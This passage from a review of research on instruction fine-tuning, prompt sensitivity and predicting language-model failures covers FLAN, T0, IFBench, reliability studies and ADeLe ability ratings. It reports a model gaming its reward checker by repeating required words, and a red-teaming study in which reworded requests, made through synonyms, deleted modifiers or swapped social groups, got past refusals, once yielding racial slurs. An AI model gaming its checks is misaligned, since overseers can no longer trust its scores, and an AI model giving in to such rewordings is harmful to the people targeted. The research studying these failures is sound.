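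Finally, developers test the model on tasks held out of training. Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters of similar tasks. To test natural language inference, for instance, they removed every dataset of that type from training, along with the paraphrase datasets, which involve a similar comparison of two sentences. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested.

### Four early projects

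FLAN was fine-tuned from a causal decoder with 137 billion parameters, in less than 2% as many steps as pretraining took. It outscored the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no examples in the prompt for either model. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues used spare labelled data to choose the best template for each dataset. Someone with a new request has no such data, so the result slightly overstates how well FLAN would handle one.

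The gains were also uneven. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference that present an unfinished sentence, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, so an instruction to do so adds little and can even lower scores. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending, T0's median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%.

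T0 is an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth of FLAN's size. Sanh and colleagues trained a single model without four types of task: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, identifying which meaning of a word is used, and choosing the end of a sentence. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets. It also beat its base model on all 11, which is better evidence for the method because the two models differed only in the training on many tasks.

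In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks covering 76 types and 55 languages. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of correct and incorrect answers. They reserved 154 tasks for testing and dropped from training any task drawn from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, beat InstructGPT, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter instruction-following model, by 9.9 points on the 119 English test tasks.

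The prompts behind that result normally included two worked examples, so this was not zero-shot transfer. The score also measured how much a model's wording overlapped with a reference answer, which probably favoured a model trained on answers in the style of these datasets over one trained to please human raters. Still, people judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference answers 77% of the time.

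Later in 2022, Google combined several of these collections into a pool of 1,836 tasks and fine-tuned its PaLM models on it, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. This larger pool is the FLAN collection used in the architecture experiments. It included chains of thought, answers with the reasoning written out before the conclusion. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of model designs, lists an average improvement of 9.4% for the resulting model, Flan-PaLM. That figure combines the effects of more tasks, larger models and worked reasoning, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

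### More tasks, more wordings and larger models

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on between one and seven clusters of tasks and tested them on three other clusters. Average performance rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis and had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, starting with those that contained the most tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of clusters from the effect of which clusters were used. Wang, Mishra and colleagues also found that more diverse training tasks and larger models improved transfer to new tasks.

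Sanh and colleagues separately varied the number of prompts per dataset and the number of training datasets. Increasing the prompts from one per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reversed or altered the original task then raised the median on 9 datasets and narrowed the spread on 8. Increasing the training datasets from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five datasets they tested but narrowed the spread on only one. Increasing them from 49 to 55 raised all five medians again and narrowed the spread on two.

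So a model can get better at unfamiliar tasks without becoming less sensitive to how a user phrases them. This is limited but direct evidence that transfer can improve without making a model's behavior more predictable. A developer who sees the average score rise after adding training tasks has learned little about whether the next user's wording will work.

The effect of model size is less settled. Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Fine-tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks at the two largest sizes and worsened it at the other three. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks. But Sanh and colleagues found gains with a model of only 3 billion parameters, so capacity cannot be the full explanation.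 To explain the difference, Sanh and colleagues pointed to T0's more varied prompts and its different architecture and pretraining objective. The 8-billion threshold seems specific to Wei and colleagues' training setup, and smaller models now routinely follow instructions.

More recently, researchers have tested whether task diversity also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model tries a task, a program scores its attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to ten kinds of optimisation puzzle, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They tested it on unrelated benchmarks of logic, maths, science and instruction following. Its average score rose from 50.4 before training to 53.0 with three kinds of puzzle, 52.9 with five, 53.1 with seven and 53.6 with ten.

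Li, Fang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the amount of data. Their results are only weak evidence for this, because the first three puzzles account for 2.6 of the 3.2 points gained, and the differences after that are small enough to be noise. The more striking result is that practice on route-finding helped with unrelated questions at all. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 written solutions to the ten puzzles, its average on the outside benchmarks fell to 38.4. The solutions came from a much larger model, so the two runs differ in data as well as method, but training on ten tasks clearly did not guarantee transfer.

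### A new skill, or access to old ones?

There are two main accounts of what instruction fine-tuning does. One is that it teaches the model a general skill of working out what task an instruction describes. The other is that the model acquired nearly all its abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only makes them easy to elicit.

In the main experiment supporting the general-skill account, Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data. They fine-tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, so that a translation example was an English sentence followed by the French one. They trained another with the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters, so practice at many tasks was not enough. The model also needed practice at connecting instructions with answers. The model trained on bare inputs was at a disadvantage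 because it had not been trained on instructions before being tested with them. The model trained with names is a fairer comparison because Wei and colleagues also tested it with names, although a name gives less information about an unfamiliar task than a full instruction does.

If this account is right, examples should teach more when the answer really depends on the instruction. Often it doesn't. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, point out that the same sentence might be a good response to "answer the question" and to "summarise the passage". They have a model invent other instructions $I_1,\dots,I_K$ for the same input $X$, and then compare how likely the answer $Y$ is under the real instruction $I$ and under the invented ones:

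$$\text{TSS}=\log\frac{p(Y\mid I,X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(Y\mid I_k,X)}$$

Suppose an answer has probability 0.6 under its real instruction. If its average probability under the alternative instructions is 0.5, the score is log 1.2, or about 0.18, and a model learns little about instructions from the example. If the average is 0.01, the score is about 4.1. Kadasi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples often worked better than fine-tuning on examples chosen for the quality of their answers, particularly when they kept only a small part of the data. But their models had about a billion parameters or fewer, and the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which did not directly measure how well the models handled new instructions.

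The case for the other account begins with *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023), which proposes the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples they had assembled, in which the prompts were varied and the answers shared a uniform, helpful style. A thousand examples cannot contain most of the tasks that people give a chatbot, so if such a model handles those tasks well, it must have learned how to do them in pretraining.

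LIMA-style studies often judge a model by how often raters prefer its answers, and a pleasant style can win comparisons without improving accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with copies each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school maths or multi-step reasoning questions. The specialised copies did far better on their own tasks, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style. A weaker version of that idea could still be true, because 1,000 maths solutions may mostly teach a model to write out steps it could already perform.

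Experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues give evidence for both accounts. In many cases, a model trained only on the prompts, with no weight on the answers, followed instructions better than its base model. The model cannot have learned the tasks from answers that carried no weight, so it must already have had some of the ability. With standard training, however, the LIMA examples gave the lowest average score of the three datasets for all five models, trailing a 150,000-example mixture by 4 to 11 points. The mixture includes FLAN data, which resembles some of the benchmark questions, so part of that gap may come from familiarity with their format.

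It is likely that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and fine-tuning determines how reliably the model uses it when instructed. This makes prediction harder, because a developer can inspect the fine-tuning tasks and still not know what the model can do. Its abilities depend on a much larger body of text that nobody has read in full.

Recent work has also used instruction data for pretraining. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned about 18 million real queries into templates and matched them with web documents that contained suitable answers. This produced more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers, enough to pretrain models on these pairs alone. On MixEval, a selection of questions from existing benchmarks, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 33.0, compared with 24.0 for one trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary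 text.

The 9-point gap compares a model that has practised answering questions with a base model that has not, so it is not quite a fair measure. A better comparison is with a model pretrained on another synthetic set of questions and answers, which scored 27.1. Patel and colleagues suggest that their advantage comes partly from variety. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of their instructions. But the number of distinct templates in use grows slowly, roughly as the 0.24 power of the number of documents, so ten times as many documents use only about 1.7 times as many templates.

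### Constraints that training did not include

People often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a phrase to include. IFEval, a popular test of whether models meet such conditions, uses 25 types that a short program can check. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 types. They built IFBench, which attaches 58 new types to user requests that had not been public. Two strong models at the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

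Part of that drop must come from IFBench being harder, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included hard conditions, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. A model that had never seen either test would probably also do worse on IFBench, so the gap between the two scores overstates the overfitting. The scores are also from 2025 models and are a poor guide to current ones.

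The training experiments used reinforcement learning, with a program checking whether each answer met its conditions. Every run included 29 new types of condition that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many IFEval types the training included. A developer can therefore raise a model's IFEval score by training on that test's conditions without a matching improvement on other conditions, and someone reading only that score would overestimate how well the model handles new ones.

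A similar problem appeared when models were tested on familiar types of conditions with new numbers. In one run, the model was trained to keep its answers within limits of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that excluded the test values consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test's own range, and often better. This is cleaner evidence of overfitting than the gap between IFEval and IFBench, because only the training differs, not the test.

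Pyatkin and colleagues got substantial transfer. Training raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Training on requests that combined up to five or six conditions also helped, even though the tests never combine more than three. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, using certain words in the answer, one model just repeated those words over and over.

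That output suggests that the model had learned to satisfy the checker, which during training had usually looked the same as helping the user. Adding a reward for general quality raised the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30. The model's behaviour on new requests depended on whether training favoured satisfying the checker or helping the user, and a score on checkable conditions alone would not have shown the difference.

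### Why "unseen" is hard to guarantee

All of these results depend on the test tasks being new to the model, but researchers use "new" in several ways. The museum question could be a new item from a dataset used in training, an item from a new dataset of a type used in training, or an example of a type absent from training. Wei and colleagues set a strict standard by excluding the whole type from fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that assigning datasets to types involves judgement. A slightly different grouping could change whether the same model meets that standard. Sanh and colleagues made a similar judgement when they held out sentence completion, partly because it may be too similar to natural language inference.

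A task held out of fine-tuning may still appear in the pretraining data. FLAN's base model was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, including many web pages. Sanh and colleagues note that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the same data someone would use to train a model to answer trivia. They suspect that such pages explain much of base models' zero-shot ability. Both teams looked for leaked test data, and neither found evidence that it had distorted their results. But these searches only detect copied test items, so they can't rule out that the model had trained on other examples of the task.

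The problem grows with the amount of training data. Patel and colleagues removed text that matched their benchmarks word for word, which leaves paraphrases in place. More fundamentally, their 18 million templates come from questions people ask online and requests they make of chatbots, so few ordinary requests can be entirely unlike all of them. Outsiders can check even less about commercial models because their developers rarely publish the training data.

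Tests also stop being new to models once developers train for them. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, said they had generated training examples from the types of condition used in IFEval. Generating fresh test items by program, as Li, Fang and colleagues did with their puzzles, means a model cannot have memorised the answers, but it does not make the task new, since finding the shortest route between cities is a standard textbook problem.

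Whether a model succeeds through general skill or because its training included something similar matters a great deal for prediction, though it hardly matters to a user. A high score on tasks that only appeared to be new is weak evidence of how the model will handle requests that really are new.

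## Whether people can anticipate where stronger models fail

People who use a language model can't inspect its training data, so they mostly decide what to trust it with based on how hard a task looks and how well the model has done so far. This works only if models fail where people expect them to. Models fail more often on tasks that people find hard, but they also fail on some easy ones, and people often don't notice.

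### The 2024 study

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve from BLOOM, a family built by an open scientific collaboration. Some are base models. Developers had fine-tuned the others to follow instructions and, in many cases, to satisfy human raters or avoid harmful output. Nine of the fine-tuned models (six BLOOM, three LLaMA) have an exactly matching base version, so differences within those pairs come from the fine-tuning.

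The questions covered five areas:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
- multiple-choice science, from basic facts to graduate level
- transforming information, such as rescheduling an agenda or alphabetising the drugs in a patient's notes

Zhou and colleagues asked every question in 15 natural wordings and sorted the responses, about 4.2 million in total, into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses include refusals, excuses and text that doesn't amount to an answer.

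Zhou and colleagues also ran two studies with people, most of them not experts. In one, participants judged how difficult the questions were and tried to answer them. The researchers used the results to place each question on a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scored 97. In the other study, participants marked each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

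### Three measures of reliability

Difficulty concordance measures whether a model's errors fall on the questions people find hard. A model gets a perfect score if it answers every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and none above it. The score depends on how easy the errors are to anticipate, not how few there are. A model that was right 95% of the time at every level would score lower than one that solved the easier half and failed the rest, although most people would prefer the more accurate model.

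Prudence is the share of answers that are either correct or avoidant. Zhou and colleagues also calculate how often a model that fails to give a correct answer gives a wrong one instead of declining:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{avoidant}}$$

If a model gets 60 questions right out of 100, declines 10 and gets 30 wrong, this share is 75%.

Prompting stability measures whether rewording a question changes the result. Pick a question and wording at random from those the model got right, then pick another wording of the same question, and find the chance that it is right again. Do the same for the failures, and average the two:

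$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{right again}\mid\text{right})+P(\text{not right again}\mid\text{not right})\right]$$

The result is 1 if wording never matters and 0.5 if the outcome under one wording doesn't help predict the outcome under another. A model that got 90% of the wordings of every question right would also score 0.5, because $(0.9+0.1)/2=0.5$, so a very accurate model can be unstable by this measure.

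### What improved and what got worse

| | Larger models | Fine-tuned models, compared with base models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | More | More |
| Stability when reworded | Best in the strongest fine-tuned models | Better, most clearly in the GPT family |
| Incorrect answers | More among base models, with no general fall | Many more |
| Avoidant answers | Fewer among base models | Many fewer |
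| Match between errors and human difficulty | No clear improvement | Worse for correct answers |

Human difficulty still predicted well whether a model would be right, in nearly every case. But models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard ones.

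Models did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder, except in a few cases where the correlation was weak. Participants checking the answers did not make up for this, since they could recognise a question as hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. Relying on the answers was reasonably safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where both the models' errors and the participants' oversights were rare enough. Anagrams are easy to check by comparing the letters.

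### Did larger models become less reliable?

In "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable", Zhou and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that people can tell where the errors will be. The title would be wrong if it meant being right more often, because accuracy rose with both size and fine-tuning. Their evidence for the narrower claim is good, though the drop in avoidance looks worse than it was. Base models mostly "avoided" questions by producing text that didn't answer them. A user would notice this and not be misled, but the models weren't declining to answer because they were unsure. Fine-tuned models more often said that they did not know, although not consistently.

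Tests of newer models suggest that making models stronger does not inevitably reduce avoidance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, graded seven models on part of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies Zhou and colleagues' formula to those results. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect as a share of all that were not correct |
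|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 25.5 | 53.6 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 10.6 | 83 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 39.2 | 56.7 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 3.7 | 95.3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 97.2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 50 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, correct answers more than doubled and incorrect ones fell. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, both nearly doubled because GPT-4.1 rarely declined to answer. When the two models answered, they were right about equally often (45% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4.1). GPT-4.1 would therefore have been worse for someone who treats a refusal as useful information, but not for someone who only cares whether the answers given can be trusted.

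Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the same size but decline to answer at very different rates. This suggests that abstention depends more on how developers train a model than on how strong it is. Zhou and colleagues suspected this because fine-tuning had usually penalised hedged answers.

The evidence about easy questions is thinner. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also published dozens of examples from four models released too late for the main study: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For instance, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They call these examples anecdotal, and the examples can't show how common such errors were. The Universitat Politècnica de València said in its press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that the same problems persisted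 in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it didn't mention this limitation.

Kim, Gu and colleagues have better evidence that models can still fail on easy problems. They tested several newer models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on school maths problems whose numbers can be changed. The models failed systematically on some problems. By concentrating on problems where failures were likely, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs to measure reliability than with uniform sampling. Systematic failures are easier to predict because a developer can find them and an assessor might learn to recognise them, but this doesn't help a user who sees only an ordinary school maths problem.

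Nobody seems to have repeated the whole 2024 design, with human ratings of difficulty and people checking the answers, on models from 2025 or 2026. There is therefore little support among current models for the general claim that stronger models are less reliable, but more support for the warning that success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones.

### The same question in different words

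Zhou and colleagues illustrate sensitivity to wording with two requests, "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =". A person reads these as the same question, but a model receives two different sequences of tokens. In its pretraining text, a sum ending in an equals sign was probably followed by the result most of the time, while a sentence beginning with "Add" could continue in many ways. A model may therefore get the sum right in one form and wrong in the other. A user who tried only one form would then either overestimate the model or conclude that it can't add.

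*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) showed that models learning a task from a few examples often learned just as fast with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. Faghih and colleagues cite a later study in which Sclar and colleagues changed only trivial formatting and moved accuracy by up to 76 points, though a swing that large was not typical.

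Faghih and colleagues tested how paraphrasing factual and mathematical questions affected 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1. They had another model write the paraphrases, filtered out those that changed the meaning, and set the tested models to answer deterministically to rule out ordinary variation between runs. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B (a small model from Alibaba) scored 16.9% on the original questions and the same when the researchers used its most common result across each question's paraphrases. However, the result changed on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. A developer could therefore have predicted this model's overall score accurately and still been wrong about nearly a quarter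 of the questions.

Larger models were generally more consistent across paraphrases of the same question, but not on every test. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of questions with conflicting results fell from 48% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 16% for the largest. On SimpleQA, the share was higher for GPT-4.1 (30%) than for GPT-4.1 mini (18%), even though GPT-4.1 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. The smallest Qwen3 model answered no SimpleQA questions correctly, and its results were among the most consistent. Wording seems to matter most for questions at the limit of a model's knowledge, and a hard test may contain more of these for a stronger model.

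Some of the instability probably comes from flaws in the paraphrases. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy fell by between 3.3 and 6.4 points, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. If the paraphrases were perfect, we might expect the best models to lose less. Human checkers did not accept all the paraphrases they sampled, so some may have dropped information or become ambiguous. The original questions may also have been in the models' training data, which would make any rewording look harmful.

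Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase the question themselves before answering. Accuracy rose for six of them, but some of the seven also guessed far more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its incorrect answers from 39.5% to 68.2%.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on a stricter version of IFEval, the test of checkable conditions. They expanded each request into ten related prompts and counted a success only if the model handled all ten. Some prompts reworded the request, some added a harmless extra condition, and some changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, from 95.9% on the original test to about 78% on the stricter one. Qwen3 0.6B's score fell by 61.8%.

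The GPT-5 result is more encouraging than it looks. If the model had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would have passed all ten only $0.959^{10}$, or 66%, of the time. Unless the new prompts were easier than the originals, its failures must have been concentrated in certain requests. Concentrated failures are easier to find by testing, because a request that fails in one form is more likely to fail in another.

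Models of similar strength differ in how sensitive they are to wording. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores from 0.50 to 1.00 for consistency under rephrasing among leading models of that year, although nearly all did well at abstract reasoning. Dong and colleagues likewise found that Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on the original test but 7th on the stricter one.

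### Does instruction fine-tuning narrow the spread?

Published results disagree on whether fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to prompt wording. Zhou and colleagues found fine-tuned models generally more stable than base models. Two more recent papers, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), review other research and conclude that instruction fine-tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce sensitivity to wording. The second paper also cites a study of Llama 2's chat models, in which the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, although average performance improved.

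Part of the disagreement may come from which models researchers compare. A fine-tuned model and an unrelated base model differ in many ways besides fine-tuning. Choi (2026) avoided this problem in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* by testing the same models before and after fine-tuning on a single task, deciding whether a passage answers a search query. Choi fine-tuned each model with one fixed instruction and measured how much its performance varied across unseen paraphrases of that instruction.

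Fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation across paraphrases by 54 to 71% for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model already varied much less, and fine-tuning made no clear difference to its variation overall, though the choice of training instruction did affect how much it varied afterwards. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce variation across paraphrases on a task the model was trained on. It doesn't show that training on many tasks does the same for tasks the model has never seen. On unseen tasks in the T0 experiments, adding wordings helped more consistently than adding tasks.

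Choi also found that the scoring method can change the conclusion. On a second task, judging whether products matched a search, the 8-billion-parameter model seemed more sensitive after fine-tuning when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities it gave to the two permitted answers. Average accuracy was similar under both methods, and the model almost always gave a valid answer, so formatting errors can't explain the difference. Some of the sensitivity reported in published studies may therefore be due to the scoring method.

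Most likely, instruction fine-tuning often narrows the spread in results across wordings, especially for weaker models and for tasks covered in training, but does not eliminate it. Developers still have to test several wordings of anything important.

### Rewording safety tests

Wording matters more when a model is supposed to refuse. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Moshood, Bolante and colleagues tested whether refusals by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 survive small changes to a request. Developers describe a model's behaviour and safety test results in its system card. The researchers treated each claim in these cards as a specification and looked for prompts that could contradict it.

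Of 56 published safety claims on self-harm, violence and bias, only 29 could be checked by sending the model prompts. SORRY-Bench, an existing collection of unsafe requests, had relevant prompts for just 17 of those 29. So a standard benchmark can fail to cover even published claims about safe behaviour on the same subject.

Moshood and colleagues then took 97 requests from SORRY-Bench and produced 1,836 variants by swapping in synonyms, adding or deleting a modifier, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "a person" or replacing one social group with another. For example, they deleted "wilfully" from a request for ways to wilfully sabotage someone's profession. Claude refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93.

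Automated graders flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but seemed to comply with a reworded version. Three researchers checked all of them and confirmed 19. In most of the rest, the rewording had removed the harmful intent or the model had not really complied. Automated grading alone would have overstated the number of failures about sixteenfold, which is a reason to be careful with studies of rewording that lack a human check.

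The 19 confirmed cases make up only about 0.6% of the roughly 3,400 responses to variants of refused requests. But 11 of the 167 combinations of model and refused request (6.6%) produced at least one confirmed failure across about 20 variants each. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 refused a request for racial slurs as first written, then supplied a list when the request named a different ethnic group and asked on behalf of "them". Testing only the original wording would have missed this failure, which recurred in all four repeat runs of the variant.

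Moshood and colleagues judged that the failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims for which a refusal was the right test and suitable prompts existed. That count depends on how one reads the claims. For example, they linked the slur request to a statement that Claude's errors on a question-answering test of bias do not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs, which Anthropic may not have meant as a promise about all requests. The researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a failed refusal would contradict. They also checked only the cases that the graders had flagged, so they may have missed some failures. There is firmer evidence that these two models usually, but not always, still refuse a request when it is reworded.

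### How people generalise from one answer to another

People also judge a model by its earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how they do this. They asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for models.

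For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. After a model got an easy question wrong, people doubted it on hard ones, but a right answer to an easy question changed their estimates little.

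These habits matter because people decide what to use a model for. An ordinary evaluation scores a model $f$ on a fixed mix of questions, $\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f)$, where $p(x)$ is the share of question $x$ in the mix and $t$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. In use, the mix depends on what people believe the model can do, so its performance is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f)$$

where $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those people choose to ask that model.

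This means a stronger model can do worse in use if its abilities don't follow the order people expect. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable calculus. If users correctly limit the first model to arithmetic, it is always right. If they see the second model solve multivariable problems, assume it can do all maths, and ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is wrong a third of the time.

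Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models for this effect by scoring how well predicted human expectations matched each model's answers. They calculated scores first for someone willing to use a model they thought at least 50% likely to be right, and then for more cautious users. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst (0.466). At the 99% threshold, where misplaced trust counts 99 times as much as a missed opportunity, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca scored best (0.392).

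The reversal at 99% is weak evidence, because the scores are very close and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. People's predicted expectation of success on those questions was a little over 60% for all eight models. People were therefore about equally overconfident about every model, so the data barely support the claim that they were more overconfident about GPT-4.

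There is still good reason to think stronger models can mislead people more. People most often revise their expectations after seeing a wrong answer, and stronger models give fewer of them. Stronger models also solve more hard problems, which leads people to assume they can solve easy ones. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, people who saw Llama 2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

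Current models would get most of these particular questions right. People's expectations may also have changed, because many now have years of experience with language models, whereas the survey showed them only one answer from an unnamed model. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time for this reason.

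## Predicting success on new tasks from the abilities they require

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, predicts whether a model will get a question right from systematic ratings of what the question requires, rather than from someone's rough impression of its difficulty. It is meant to fix a problem with earlier assessors, which usually did badly on tasks unlike those in their training data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2024 study of reliability.

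### Rating what a question requires

Each question gets a rating from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high) on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, which make a question harder without requiring more ability. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

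For each scale, GPT-4o received the question and a rubric that describes every level with three example questions, and it reasoned step by step before choosing a level.

To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues intended level $l$ to mean that a random group of $10^l$ people would nearly always include someone who could answer correctly. This is only a rule of thumb. If it held exactly and "nearly always" meant 95% of the time, between 3% and 26% of people could answer a level-2 question. But more people than that could probably answer one of the level-2 questions, which only asks how long a 4 cm by 6 cm picture becomes when enlarged to a width of 10 cm.

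Five members of the team checked the ratings on 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. They then discussed their larger differences and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied science (0.75). Values above 0.7 usually count as good, though people outside the team might have agreed less.

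### From results to abilities

The test battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 and dropped about 27%, mostly because GPT-4o judged the question or its recorded answer to be poor, or because two automated graders disagreed about a response. They ran 15 models on the rest: six from OpenAI, five from the Llama 3 family, and four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, its much larger reasoning model. (Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering.)

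For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level of demand. Most questions require several abilities at once, so the point for natural science at level 3, for example, uses only questions rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. They then fitted the S-shaped curve from the standard model of test-taking, $\sigma(s(\theta-d))$, where $s$ is the steepness and the level of demand $d$ replaces difficulty. A model's ability $\theta$ is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The 18 abilities form the model's ability profile, and the 18 ratings of a question form its demand profile.

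An ability depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions used for its natural-science curve. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times in that set would lower its average to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

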